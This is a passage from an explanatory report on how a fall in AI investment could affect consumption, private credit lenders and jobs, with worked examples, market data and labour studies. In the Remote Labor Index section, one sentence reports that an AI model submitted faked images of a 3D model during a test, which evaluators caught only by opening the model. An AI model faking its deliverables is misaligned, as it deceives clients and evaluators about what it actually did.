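The investment figure is small because much of the equipment comes from abroad. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $70 million of that goes on imported chips and machinery, US output rises by only $30 million. Cancelling the project would reduce US output by $30 million, and the exporting countries would lose the rest. According to EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026), Menzie Chinn, an economist who writes the blog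 Econbrowser, also expects imports to limit the direct effect, but he thinks a downturn could slow consumer spending by reducing shareholders' wealth.

Economists disagree about how much households cut their spending when they lose a dollar of share wealth. Dean Baker's *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (2026) uses the conventional estimate of about 3 cents a year, and Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026) uses a more recent estimate of 2.6 cents. Furman puts the effect since the pandemic at just 1 cent, according to Baker. Baker calculates that a 30% fall in US shares would wipe out roughly $24 trillion. US consumer spending was about $22.5 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so that loss would reduce it by about 3% using the conventional estimate and about 1% using Furman's.

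| Spending cut per dollar lost | Used by | Yearly cut after a $24 trillion loss | Share of consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | Furman | $240 billion | 1.1% |
| 2.6 cents | Econbrowser | about $620 billion | 2.8% |
| 3 cents | Baker | $720 billion | 3.2% |

At 3 cents, the cut is a little more than 2% of GDP. Baker thinks that this, together with a collapse in AI investment, would almost certainly cause a recession. At 1 cent, a recession would probably need some further cause.

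Furman notes that consumption is not unusually high as a share of GDP, despite five years of large gains in share prices. If households spent little of those gains, they have little spending to cut when the gains disappear. Baker suspects that consumption statistics miss some of the spending because they count home purchases as investment. A family that buys a more expensive house may well think of it as spending its new wealth. In that case, a crash could hurt the housing market more than retailers.

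Chinn cites an estimate by the economists Bigot and Espic that is harder to reconcile with Furman's. They attribute about half of the 2% growth in US consumption in 2025, or a little over $200 billion, to stock market wealth. At 1 cent of extra spending per dollar of added wealth, that would have required gains of more than $20 trillion. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026) also find substantive declines in consumption when they model falls of 25%, 35% and 50% in the S&P 500.

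Some evidence suggests the effect has shrunk. The research that Econbrowser draws on estimates that it fell from 3.4 cents in 2000 to 2.6 cents in 2019 because wealth became more concentrated. Three cents may therefore be too high today, but the case for 1 cent relies heavily on one ratio from a period when the pandemic and inflation also changed how people spent.

Even if Furman is right about both investment and consumption, his figures don't contradict the Bank of England's scenario, because they cover construction and share prices, while half of the damage in the scenario comes from more expensive credit. Furman treats the financial system separately because he doesn't think it can be modelled in the same way, and he says that is where he would expect a big problem to appear.

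### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Falls in share prices in the autumn were an early test of these arguments. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Econbrowser put the loss of wealth that week at about $3 trillion, enough to reduce yearly consumption by around $80 billion, or less than 0.4%. Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value in the week before the Bank of England's report of November 26, then recovered part of it. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq fell again on December 4, to 24,187 according to Xinhua, which was slightly below its level a month earlier.

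The wider market held up better. In mid-November the S&P 500 was only about 5% below its recent high, according to Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026). Part of the trouble came from scandals surrounding Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned on November 12, and had little to do with the prospects for AI.

Some of the expected amplifiers did appear. Hedge funds reduced their borrowing, which made the price swings larger, but the Bank of England found that little of the stress spread to other markets. The Federal Reserve's credit data run only to late October. Up to then, spreads had barely changed for companies with good ratings and had risen slightly for weaker ones, according to 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*, written for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Business development companies were still limiting withdrawals.

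The weakest AI borrowers were under more obvious strain by late November. CoreWeave, which borrows to buy Nvidia chips and rents them out, had issued bonds paying 9.6% interest. Furman reports that they were trading at a yield of about 15%, and that insurance against a CoreWeave default cost about 12% a year. A company that has to pay such rates on new debt can't easily keep expanding, although the interest it pays on its existing bonds doesn't change.

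The sell-off is decent evidence that a fall of 5% in the S&P 500 and 12% in the Nasdaq need not disrupt lending. The Bank of England's scenario involves a fall of 45% and a steep rise in credit spreads, neither of which happened in the autumn.

### Which borrowers do lenders trust?

Furman finds high yields like CoreWeave's reassuring. He argues that financial crises begin with assets that everyone considers safe, and that investors in the weakest parts of the AI boom are already demanding higher returns for the risk. He also considers the financial system much stronger than in 2007. Many private credit funds have only about one dollar of debt for each dollar of capital, so a 10% loss on their assets would reduce their capital by 20% and leave them solvent. The central banks don't predict a crisis either, but in November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular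 and opaque" and said that stress in one area had become more likely to spread to another.

Lenders are much less nervous about the hyperscalers. Most of these companies have credit ratings of AA− or better, and in July the Bank of England noted that investors had easily absorbed their bonds. Much of the riskier debt also depends on the hyperscalers, because lenders rely on their leases and guarantees when financing weaker companies. By Furman's own reasoning, the hyperscalers' promises deserve the closest attention because investors treat them as the safe part of the AI boom.

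## What happens to lenders when AI makes established companies obsolete?

A company can lose most of its value because of AI even if it never invested in AI. Many software companies charge a monthly fee for each employee who uses their product. If AI takes over part of those employees' work, customers need fewer subscriptions. Customers may also have AI write a replacement for the software, or use that possibility to bargain for a lower price.

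Most of a software company's costs stay the same when its revenue falls, so a small loss of revenue can cause a large loss of earnings. A company with annual revenue of $300 million and costs of $200 million earns $100 million. If revenue falls by 10% and costs don't change, earnings fall by 30%, to $70 million.

As with AI shares, the value of the company can fall before its earnings do, because buyers usually pay a multiple of yearly earnings, and that multiple depends on how fast they expect earnings to grow. If a buyer requires a return of 10% a year and expects earnings to grow by 3.3% a year, the company is worth about 15 times its earnings. If the buyer instead expects earnings to shrink by 2.5% a year, its value falls to 8 times earnings. One impressive AI product may be enough to change the buyer's forecast.

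### From the company to its lenders

Private equity firms buy companies partly with borrowed money, which the acquired company then has to repay. Suppose a firm buys the software company above for $1.5 billion, or 15 times earnings. It puts in $900 million, and lenders provide the other $600 million, or six times earnings. The Bank of England's July report found that the median UK company with private equity or private credit funding also owed about six times its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

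| Yearly earnings | Multiple | Company's value | Owners' loss | Lenders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 15 | $1,500 million | none | none |
| $70 million | 15 | $1,050 million | $450 million | none |
| $100 million | 8 | $800 million | $700 million | none |
| $70 million | 8 | $560 million | $900 million | $40 million (7%) |
| $50 million | 5 | $250 million | $900 million | $350 million (58%) |

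The lenders could withstand a fall in either earnings or the multiple, but not both. AI can easily cause both, because when customers cancel subscriptions, potential buyers of the company have reason to expect more cancellations. The company is then worth 5.6 times its original earnings but owes 6 times, so its owners lose everything and its lenders are left slightly short. If customers leave in large numbers, as in the last row, the lenders lose more than half their money.

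Lenders won't recover much by selling the assets of a borrower that AI has made obsolete. *Financing the digital economy* (Doerr, 2026) describes how private credit helped fund the shift to digital business after 2020 by lending against cash flows and intangible assets, such as software. A lender can sell a failed manufacturer's machines to another manufacturer, but if a software company fails because AI has made its product unnecessary, the product is worth little to anyone else.

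The loss may take years to appear. If the company pays 10% interest, it owes $60 million a year and can still pay that from earnings of $70 million. But it can't refinance the loan when it falls due, because nobody wants to lend $600 million to a company worth $560 million. Among the UK companies that the Bank of England studied, only about 5% of private credit debt falls due by the end of 2027, but half does by 2030.

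Lenders can postpone the loss further by extending the loan or adding unpaid interest to the debt. If the company pays only half its interest in cash for two years, its debt grows to about $660 million. Unless the company's value recovers, the shortfall grows from $40 million to about $100 million over that time.

### Funds, banks and life insurers

A private credit fund may have borrowed from a bank. Suppose a fund holds $1 billion of loans, financed half by its investors and half by a bank, and a quarter of the loans are to software companies. If the software loans lose 7% of their value, the investors lose 3.5% of their capital. If the software loans lose 58%, the investors lose 29%, but the fund's loans are still worth over $850 million and it owes the bank only $500 million. The bank loses money only if the whole portfolio loses more than half its value.

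Banks are less well protected when they lend to private equity funds against the value of the companies those funds own. In the worked example, the private equity firm loses its entire $900 million before the company's lenders lose anything. Large US banks had lent $239 billion to private equity funds by October 2026 (Buttle, 2026, *Large US banks’ lending to private equity funds reaches $239bn*). Much lending to private equity funds is safer because it relies on investors' promises to put in more money rather than on the value of the companies. In the Bank of England's sample of UK-linked funds, about half had borrowed little or nothing against their assets.

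A software company may owe money to a bank and to two credit funds that borrow from the same bank. If the bank becomes worried, it can reduce its lending to the company and both funds, even if the funds lend mainly to healthy companies. The Bank of England reports that some banks have begun to examine their private-market exposures more closely after recent defaults, and that this could make loans harder to get.

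Life insurers invest in private credit because they owe most of their money many years from now and can wait for loans to be repaid. If an insurer with $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital lost 10% on $20 billion of private credit, it would lose a quarter of its capital. It may then stop buying new loans, leaving one fewer lender for companies that need to refinance.

UK life insurers' direct exposure is still modest, according to the Bank of England, but some plan to increase it. They also use funded reinsurance, in which an insurer pays another firm to take on its pension promises and the investments behind them. If that firm fails, the insurer takes back the promises, along with investments that may have lost value. The Bank's supervisors concluded that current rules don't properly reflect this risk and have proposed changes.

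### The software sell-off of early 2026

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an AI agent that does office tasks for people without technical skills. Well before that, some investors were betting that software companies' shares would fall, by borrowing the shares and selling them. S&P Global (2026) found that the borrowed shares were equal to just over 0.6% of the North American software sector's market value in the summer of 2025, about 0.85% at the end of December and 1.2% by January 20.

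An index of North American software shares lost 15% in January, its worst month since October 2008, according to The Wealth Advisor's *'Get Me Out'*. Cowork was one of several causes. Shares in video-game companies fell when Alphabet began releasing Project Genie, which creates virtual worlds from a text or image prompt. Microsoft's shares fell after a disappointing forecast for its cloud business, TechCentral.ie reported.

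On Friday, January 30, Anthropic released 11 plug-ins that adapt Cowork to legal, financial and other work, according to WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork’s Debut* (2026). The following Tuesday, software, financial and asset management shares lost $285 billion in value. Bloomberg's *Anthropic AI Tool Sparks Selloff From Software to Broader Market* (2026) reported that a group of US software shares fell 6% and an index of financial services firms fell almost 7%. The S&P 500 fell only 0.8%, according to InvestmentNews' *AI fears slam software stocks as Anthropic, Apple sharpen competition* (2026).

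Traders blamed the plug-ins, and the companies that fell furthest sold the kind of legal and data services that the plug-ins could replace. But the plug-ins had already been public for a full trading day, and US shares had risen that Monday. Some investors probably sold on Tuesday because others were selling, rather than because they had just learned something about AI.

By February 6, software shares were down more than 20% for the year, while the S&P 500 was flat, according to S&P Global. A gap that large suggests a cause specific to software rather than general worries about interest rates or the economy. But the new prices weren't necessarily right. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, argued that investors had priced in a "doomsday scenario" and that many customers wouldn't risk their data by switching to AI so soon.

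Another wave of selling came in late February, around the time the research firm Citrini published a fictional account of an economic crisis caused by AI. IBM's shares fell 13% in one day, their largest one-day fall since 2000. This time the selling quickly spread to firms that own software companies or lend to them. KKR fell 9%, and Ares, Apollo and Blackstone each fell at least 5%, according to PE Insights' *Software reset prompts recalibration across private equity portfolios*. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* reports that software shares then recovered somewhat after Anthropic formed partnerships with some of the companies that investors had expected it to harm.

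### Limits on withdrawals

The strain on lenders was most visible in funds that sell shares to wealthy individuals and let them withdraw money every quarter. Many of these are business development companies not listed on a stock exchange. The funds typically limit total withdrawals to 5% of the fund per quarter.

In the third quarter of 2026, investors in 19 of these funds asked to withdraw $13.8 billion, or 11.5% of the funds' value, and received about 40% of it. These figures come from the investment bank Robert A. Stanger, as reported in *KKR's K-FITS Met All Redemption Requests* (2026). Requests were down from 12.7% of the funds' value in the previous quarter.

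| Fund | Share of the fund that investors asked to withdraw, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blue Owl Technology Income | 39.0% |
| Blue Owl Credit Income | 16.8% |
| KKR FS Income Trust Select | 5.06% |

Blue Owl manages the first two funds, so doubts about the firm, or about private credit in general, should affect both. The gap between their requests probably reflects investors' fears about technology companies. But requests at the general fund were also more than three times the usual limit, which fear of AI alone is unlikely to explain.

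Large withdrawal requests can exaggerate how many investors want to leave. If investors ask to withdraw 39% of the fund and the limit is 5%, they get back about 13 cents for each dollar they request, so someone who needs $5,000 would have to request $39,000.

The limits have mostly worked as intended, but even withdrawals of 5% a quarter can weaken a fund that attracts no new investors. Suppose the fund with $500 million of bank debt and $500 million of investors' money borrows to pay investors who leave. After a year of withdrawals at the limit, it owes $593 million and has $407 million of investors' money left. A 10% loss on its loans would cost the remaining investors about 25% of their capital, up from 20%.

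Investors therefore have a reason to hurry, like the depositors in a bank run. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds Are in Fragile Territory* (2026), University of Pennsylvania finance professors Itay Goldstein and Yao Zeng warn of run-like conditions, citing heavy withdrawal requests, too little new money, hard-to-sell loans and expensive bank borrowing. According to a summary of their research in The Culled Criterion's *Semi-Liquid Private Credit Hits the Redemption Wall*, payouts from 52 of these funds exceeded new investment for the first time in the second quarter of 2026.

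Most private credit is less exposed to withdrawals. In the Bank of England's sample, just under a quarter of UK private credit was in funds that let investors withdraw periodically. In most of the others, investors have no right to withdraw while the fund exists.

### Other causes of the strain

Private credit had problems unrelated to AI. First Brands, which made car parts, and Tricolor, which sold cars on credit, collapsed in 2025. Market Financial Solutions, a UK mortgage lender, defaulted in February 2026. The Bank of England blames high debt, careless lending and complicated structures that made it hard for lenders to see what they had financed. It says these weaknesses may have helped hide alleged fraud. These failures gave investors good reason to distrust other private loans.

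Interest rates also rose after war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices from late February. For a company with debt of six times its earnings, each additional percentage point of interest costs 6% of earnings. Higher rates hurt companies whether or not AI threatens them, and leave those it does threaten with less money to adapt.

Credit data from before the sell-off are hard to interpret for the same reason. David Carruthers of Credit Benchmark, which compiles banks' credit assessments, says in a WTOP article that software companies' credit began to worsen in 2023 as fears of AI spread. But interest rates had also just risen sharply, which would have hurt heavily indebted software companies anyway.

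AI probably explains most of the difference in performance between software shares and the rest of the market in early 2026, and part of the withdrawals from technology funds. The evidence that AI has caused loan losses is much weaker. According to the Bank of England, prices in the wider market for risky credit had not fallen much by July, although investors were demanding noticeably more interest from the weakest borrowers.

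### Winners and losers within an industry

*Headwind or tailwind?* (Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank working paper, found that euro area banks started to treat companies in the industries AI affects as less risky. If AI threatened every company in those industries, banks should have started to treat them all as riskier.

Banks regularly estimate the probability that each borrower will default within a year. The researchers used 6.8 million quarterly records of these estimates from 2021 to 2024, covering unlisted companies in Germany, France, Italy and Spain. They ranked industries by how much of their work AI could affect and measured public attention to AI using Google searches and visits to Wikipedia pages. Attention was flat until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, then rose sharply.

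When attention rose by one standard deviation, banks lowered their estimates of default risk for companies in the most exposed quarter of industries by about 5% relative to other companies, for example from 2% to 1.9%. The reduction was about 7% for companies that used relatively little labour and about 3% for those that relied on it more, possibly because AI can cut costs for both but threatens the basic business of companies that sell people's work.

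The researchers also compared different banks' estimates for the same company in the same quarter. Banks that already lent heavily to an exposed industry became more optimistic about its companies than other banks did. These banks could have understood AI's benefits better, or they could have been slow to recognise a threat to their main customers. The data don't yet show which group was right.

In exposed industries, banks became less favourable to leading companies relative to their rivals. When attention to AI rose by one standard deviation, the market leader's estimated default risk rose by about 8% relative to the smallest company borrowing from the same bank in the same market. Leaders' estimated risk did not rise in absolute terms, but they lost part of their advantage. Their outstanding credit also fell by 3.8% relative to the smallest company's, and their relationships with banks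 ended more often.

Later repayments followed the same pattern, as leaders lost some of their advantage in avoiding late payments. The banks may have been reacting to early signs of trouble, so Buchetti and colleagues don't claim that the banks foresaw this. The study also can't separate banks refusing to lend from companies choosing to borrow less.

These results are good evidence against the idea that AI makes a whole industry a bad credit risk. AI can reduce costs for many companies in an industry while making it easier for small ones to compete with the leader. A lender would then need to know which companies will adapt, because avoiding the whole industry would mean refusing good borrowers.

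Lenders can lose money even when an industry as a whole loses no value. Suppose two companies are each worth $1 billion and owe $600 million. AI raises one company's value to $1.6 billion and lowers the other's to $400 million. An investor who owns shares in both is no worse off. A lender to both loses $200 million on the weaker company and gains nothing from the stronger one, which still owes only $600 million.

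The study also provides little evidence about the borrowers at the centre of the 2026 sell-off. Its data end in 2024, before Cowork existed, and cover European companies with bank loans rather than US software companies with heavy private credit debts. A bank that expects AI to ruin a company in three years may still give it a low chance of defaulting within one year.

### The Bank of England's private-markets exercise

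The Bank of England is studying how private equity and private credit would cope with a severe recession. The exercise examines how 46 banks, insurers, pension funds and fund managers would react to the same scenario, and whether their combined reactions would make it worse. For example, if every bank assumes it can lend less to funds while the funds keep lending, at least some of the banks must be wrong. The exercise isn't meant to show whether individual firms would survive, as an ordinary stress test is.

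In June, the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) introduced a five-year scenario that begins with disrupted trade and higher energy prices. UK output falls by 4%, and the Bank's interest rate reaches 7%. By the second year, UK technology companies have lost 20% of their revenue and 50% of their share value, and expected disruption from AI hurts software companies in particular. Some funds receive more withdrawal requests than their limits allow, and a large foreign life insurer suffers heavy losses on private investments.

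Borrowing costs for risky companies peak at around 18% in the scenario. If the software company from the worked example had to refinance its $600 million of debt at that rate, it would owe $108 million a year in interest, which is more than it earned before it lost any customers to AI.

Participants first submit their planned reactions separately. The Bank then adds them up, tells participants how others behaved, and lets them revise their answers. In October the first round was in its final stages, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The Bank planned to publish interim findings before the end of 2026 and expects to publish the final report in the first half of 2027. It is also considering AI as a subject for its next exercise.

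The current scenario includes fear of AI, but it also includes high energy prices and a shortage of computer parts, which make AI more expensive and slow its development. That would give software companies more time to adapt. If lenders cope well, the results will suggest that they can withstand a deep recession, but will be weaker evidence that they can withstand AI becoming much better and cheaper within a year.

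## How quickly could AI remove jobs?

Software shares fell within days of a new AI product, but employers take much longer to change the size of their workforce. Displacement is the loss of work or pay by people whose tasks AI takes over. Better AI causes displacement only after employers adopt it and find they need fewer people.

Suppose AI becomes able to do 60% of an occupation's tasks. Employers still have to connect it to their data, check its work and decide who is responsible for its mistakes, so a year later workers may use it for only 20% of their working time. If each hour of use saves a little over a third of an hour, AI saves about 7% of all working time. The work also becomes cheaper, and if customers order 4% more of it, employers need about 3.5% fewer people.

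Employed Americans spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and this saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours, according to surveys used in *How Much Labour Displacement* (Meng and Chen, 2026). Workers may have used some of the saved time to produce more or take longer breaks, neither of which removes jobs.

### Fewer jobs without layoffs

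Employers can shrink an occupation without dismissing anyone, because people retire, change careers or move away. If 15% of the workers leave each year and employers replace none of them, the occupation shrinks by about 39% in three years.

| Share of leavers replaced | Jobs after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half | 92.5 | 85.6 | 79.1 |
| None | 85.0 | 72.3 | 61.4 |

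The real fall would probably be slower, because people hold on to their jobs when nobody else is hiring. If only 10% of workers left each year, employment would fall by 27% over the three years.

When an occupation shrinks, hiring falls by a much larger percentage than employment. If an occupation has 100,000 workers and 15,000 leave each year, employers must hire 15,000 a year to keep it the same size. If they hire only 10,000 one year, employment falls by 5% and hiring falls by a third. This mostly hurts people looking for their first job in the occupation, who don't appear in any count of layoffs.

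### The British evidence

In February 2026 the Bank of England said that British unemployment was rising mostly because of a lack of hiring (*Bank of England risks job market to tame inflation*, The Star, 2026). Clare Lombardelli, a member of the committee that sets UK interest rates, gave a similar account in November, calling the jobs market "stuck in low gear" as employers held back on recruitment (Norman, *Bank of England warns youth jobs crisis risks leaving 'lasting scars'*, 2026).

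AI probably explains only a small part of this. Firms in the Bank of England's regular business survey estimated that AI had raised their productivity by around 0.5% over three years. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) quotes this figure from the Bank's November 2026 *Monetary Policy Report*. If firms had sold no more than before and used the whole gain to employ fewer people, employment would be about 0.5% lower. The effect on total employment has therefore probably been close to zero. Employers also had other reasons for caution, including rising energy prices, and the Bank saw signs that the labour market was stabilising.

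A national average can hide larger effects in some industries. Highly exposed occupations, in which AI could do or greatly speed up many tasks, account for 84% of employment in finance, 81% in information and communications and 63% in professional services. Bank Underground's *Canaries in the column?* (2026), a post on the Bank of England staff blog, reported that vacancies in all three had fallen steeply after earlier growth. An earlier post, Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026), judged that AI was probably worsening the slowdown in youth employment without being its only cause. Young people with little experience also lose out in ordinary downturns.

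### Young workers in the United States

ADP runs the payroll for about one in six American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used its records to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In August 2026 they extended the data to June 2026 and found no economy-wide job losses. But employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among people their age in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

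The 19% is a decline relative to other occupations, not the share of these jobs that disappeared. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the researchers' summary of the revision, reports that employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. For every 100 jobs at the start, there are now about 89 in the first group and 110 in the second, and 89 is 19% less than 110. The gap came mainly from weaker hiring, and pay hardly changed.

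Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI is a cause for several reasons. The gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology companies. Employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and held steady or rose where they mostly use it for assistance. Young people also fared worse in work that relies on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, which language models learn easily.

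They also list reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it started to open before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They don't claim to have measured how much of the gap AI caused.

Government data show a similar gap, but its size depends on the source and the method. A US Census Bureau study by Tucker found a relative decline of 12.4% and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) analysed two sets of public data. The table gives its results, converted from logarithms to percentages.

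| Estimate | Data run to | Ages | Relative decline in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, payroll records | June 2026 | 22–25 | 19% |
| Tucker, government records | mid-2025 | 22–24 | 12.4% |
| Meng and Chen, government records | end of 2025 | 22–24 | about 16% |
| Meng and Chen, household survey | September 2026 | 22–25 | about 12% |

The household survey result is sensitive to how the data are weighted. When Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation and state equal weight, regardless of size, the decline shrank to about 2%, which they couldn't distinguish from chance.

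Their finding that is hardest to reconcile with the AI explanation concerns the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. Around those recessions, young workers in the industries most exposed to AI today fell behind by about 15% and 18%, much as they have now. Something other than AI can therefore produce the same pattern.

But in those two episodes, employment in the exposed industries also fell among older workers, which has not clearly happened this time. The recent decline is also unusually large for a period without a downturn, and young people in exposed jobs have fared about as badly as in a recession. AI could explain this, but so could the post-pandemic hiring boom and the rise in interest rates that followed it.

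Studies that track individual employers also disagree. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted AI slowed their hiring of junior staff. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no extra decline in early-career jobs at workplaces that encouraged AI use. Baird and colleagues found that firms using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites work by Johnston and Makridis that linked exposure to AI to rising employment across whole sectors up to 2024.

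### How much job loss could the data hide?

Most studies that compare AI-exposed occupations with others, across workers of all ages, find no clear effect on employment. This null result may mean that AI has had no effect, or that the data are too imprecise to reveal one. Meng and Chen's *How Much Labour Displacement* (November 2026 version, which replaced an earlier paper) calculates how large an effect could have gone undetected.

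Their benchmark is the case in which employers turn all the time that AI saves into lower employment, which they call full conversion. In the US surveys, each hour of AI use saves about 0.36 hours of work. Under full conversion, an occupation that does 10% of its work with AI would therefore lose about 3.6% of its jobs. Their formula is

change in log employment = −*q* × (share of work time done with AI),

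where *q* measures how strongly employment responds. With no effect on jobs *q* is 0, and with full conversion it is 0.36.

They then estimated *q* from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. One calculation follows a design by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, and covers early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in the exposed occupations grew about 1.3% more than in the others, but the margin of error ran from 5.0% less to 7.6% more. Full conversion would have left employment in the exposed occupations about 4.6% behind, just inside that range.

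| Comparison | Largest *q* the data allow | *q* under full conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab design, 2022–2026 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Chandar design, 2022–2025 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Neither comparison can rule out that employers have already cut every job that the saved time would allow. A separate analysis of 686 occupations, based on a survey of employers, can't either. The Budget Lab result comes close to ruling it out, though. One variant, which removed an earlier trend, did rule it out until Meng and Chen increased the number of simulations from 499 to almost 2 million.

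AI saves workers at most about 2% of their hours, so even if employers had turned all of that time into job cuts, only about 2% of jobs would have been lost. The null results are therefore good evidence against a collapse in employment, but they don't show much about how employers use the saved time. If AI saved 20% of working hours, that choice could affect ten times as many jobs.

The calculation makes the strong assumptions that AI use is proportional to measured exposure and that every occupation responds in the same way. Meng and Chen also made some of their choices after seeing the results. Their figures for 22 broad groups of occupations suggest that AI use differs less between occupations than exposure implies. If so, comparing exposed occupations with others reveals even less.

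### The Remote Labor Index

Employment data show small effects, but AI's ability to do paid work has risen very fast. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Most were jobs that freelancers on Upwork had already done. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

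An AI agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps with little human help, receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if most of them judge that a reasonable client would accept its work and that it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's does. The score is the percentage of projects on which the agent succeeds.

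The July 2026 results below come from an article in the Chinese technology press, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), and the November results come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Best agent | Score | Others in the same results |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | Claude Opus 4.8, 8.3% |
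| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, about 21% |

Some of the early rise came from better test conditions. In July, a second AI inspected the agents' work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, and the other new models up to $50.

Much of an ordinary office job requires talking to clients or working in a team. The index leaves out this work, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can replace 41.3% of remote workers. The index also gives cheap and expensive projects equal weight. In the first round, Manus succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, but these made up 1.2% of the total value.

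Failed attempts also cost money. Suppose a client tries an AI agent first, at a cost of $150, and hires a freelancer for $200 if the agent fails. With a success rate of 41.3%, the client pays $267 on average, so it is cheaper to hire the freelancer straight away. If the agent costs $50, the average falls to $167, but the client still has to check the work, which can be hard. In one of the July tests, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and evaluators could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself. AI judges weren't a cheap substitute for people, since they rated GPT-5.5 almost three times as highly as human evaluators did.

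Upwork's records suggest that demand for freelancers has changed much less than AI's capabilities. Siddiq and Zhang at UCLA studied 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Clients also gave less weight to freelancers' education, experience and ratings, and more to their price. Freelancers can therefore lose income even when the number of contracts hardly falls. Some freelancers also gain. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours.

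### The case for a sudden break

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. He expects companies to move quickly from using AI to help their staff to using it to replace them, once they see the savings. By March 2026 the Bank of England was planning to model a severe AI shock, including the loan defaults that could follow job losses, according to Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026).

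The freelancer example shows why adoption could jump even if AI improves steadily. Trying the agent first saves money only if its success rate exceeds its cost divided by the freelancer's price. If the agent costs $150 and the freelancer $200, the threshold is 75%, so trying the agent first becomes cheaper when its success rate rises from 70% to 80%, but not when it rises from 60% to 70%. A price cut can have the same effect, because cutting the agent's price to $50 lowers the threshold to 25%. Firms that already subscribe to an AI service can switch to a better model without a long installation.

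Recovery could also be harder than after earlier technologies because, as the BIS warned, displaced workers may have fewer other tasks to move into. Mazeika and colleagues add that an AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably be general enough to learn new jobs too.

Unemployment also tends to rise in jumps. In its February report, the Bank of England warned that controlled increases are rare and that there are usually "turning points where unemployment rises quickly". Employers that have been unsure about AI may wait for a recession before they reorganise, and many may then do so at the same time.

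### The case for gradual change

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, expects AI to be the next technology to raise growth across the economy. But Bailey (2026) warned in a speech that past experience suggests the gains may take time, because they depend on complementary innovation, the other changes that make a new technology useful. For example, before an insurer can replace its claims staff with AI that reads claims well, it needs usable records, a way to handle appeals and someone who is legally responsible for refusals. Torsten Slok expects the labour market to take a decade or more to adjust, based on similar experience.

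Tests of real work support part of this argument. The research group Epoch AI gave AI models a set of its own regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65% on average. They argue that ordinary benchmarks exaggerate how close AI is to doing a job, partly by favouring tasks that are easy to grade. An employee may still have to find and finish what a model with that score missed.

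The World Economic Forum projects 89 million net new jobs worldwide by 2032, with AI adding 400,000 of them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Jobs & economy*. A net gain of 400,000 doesn't rule out large job losses, since the total would be the same if AI destroyed 20 million jobs and created 20.4 million. The people who lost the old jobs might not be able to do the new ones, and the losses might come years before the gains.

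Both sides could be right, but about different occupations. Projects differ in price, difficulty and the harm a mistake would do, so AI will start to pay off for different employers at different times, which makes gradual change across the economy more likely. But it could start to pay off across one large occupation within a few months if many people in it do similar work at similar pay. This is plausible for customer service but not for surgery.

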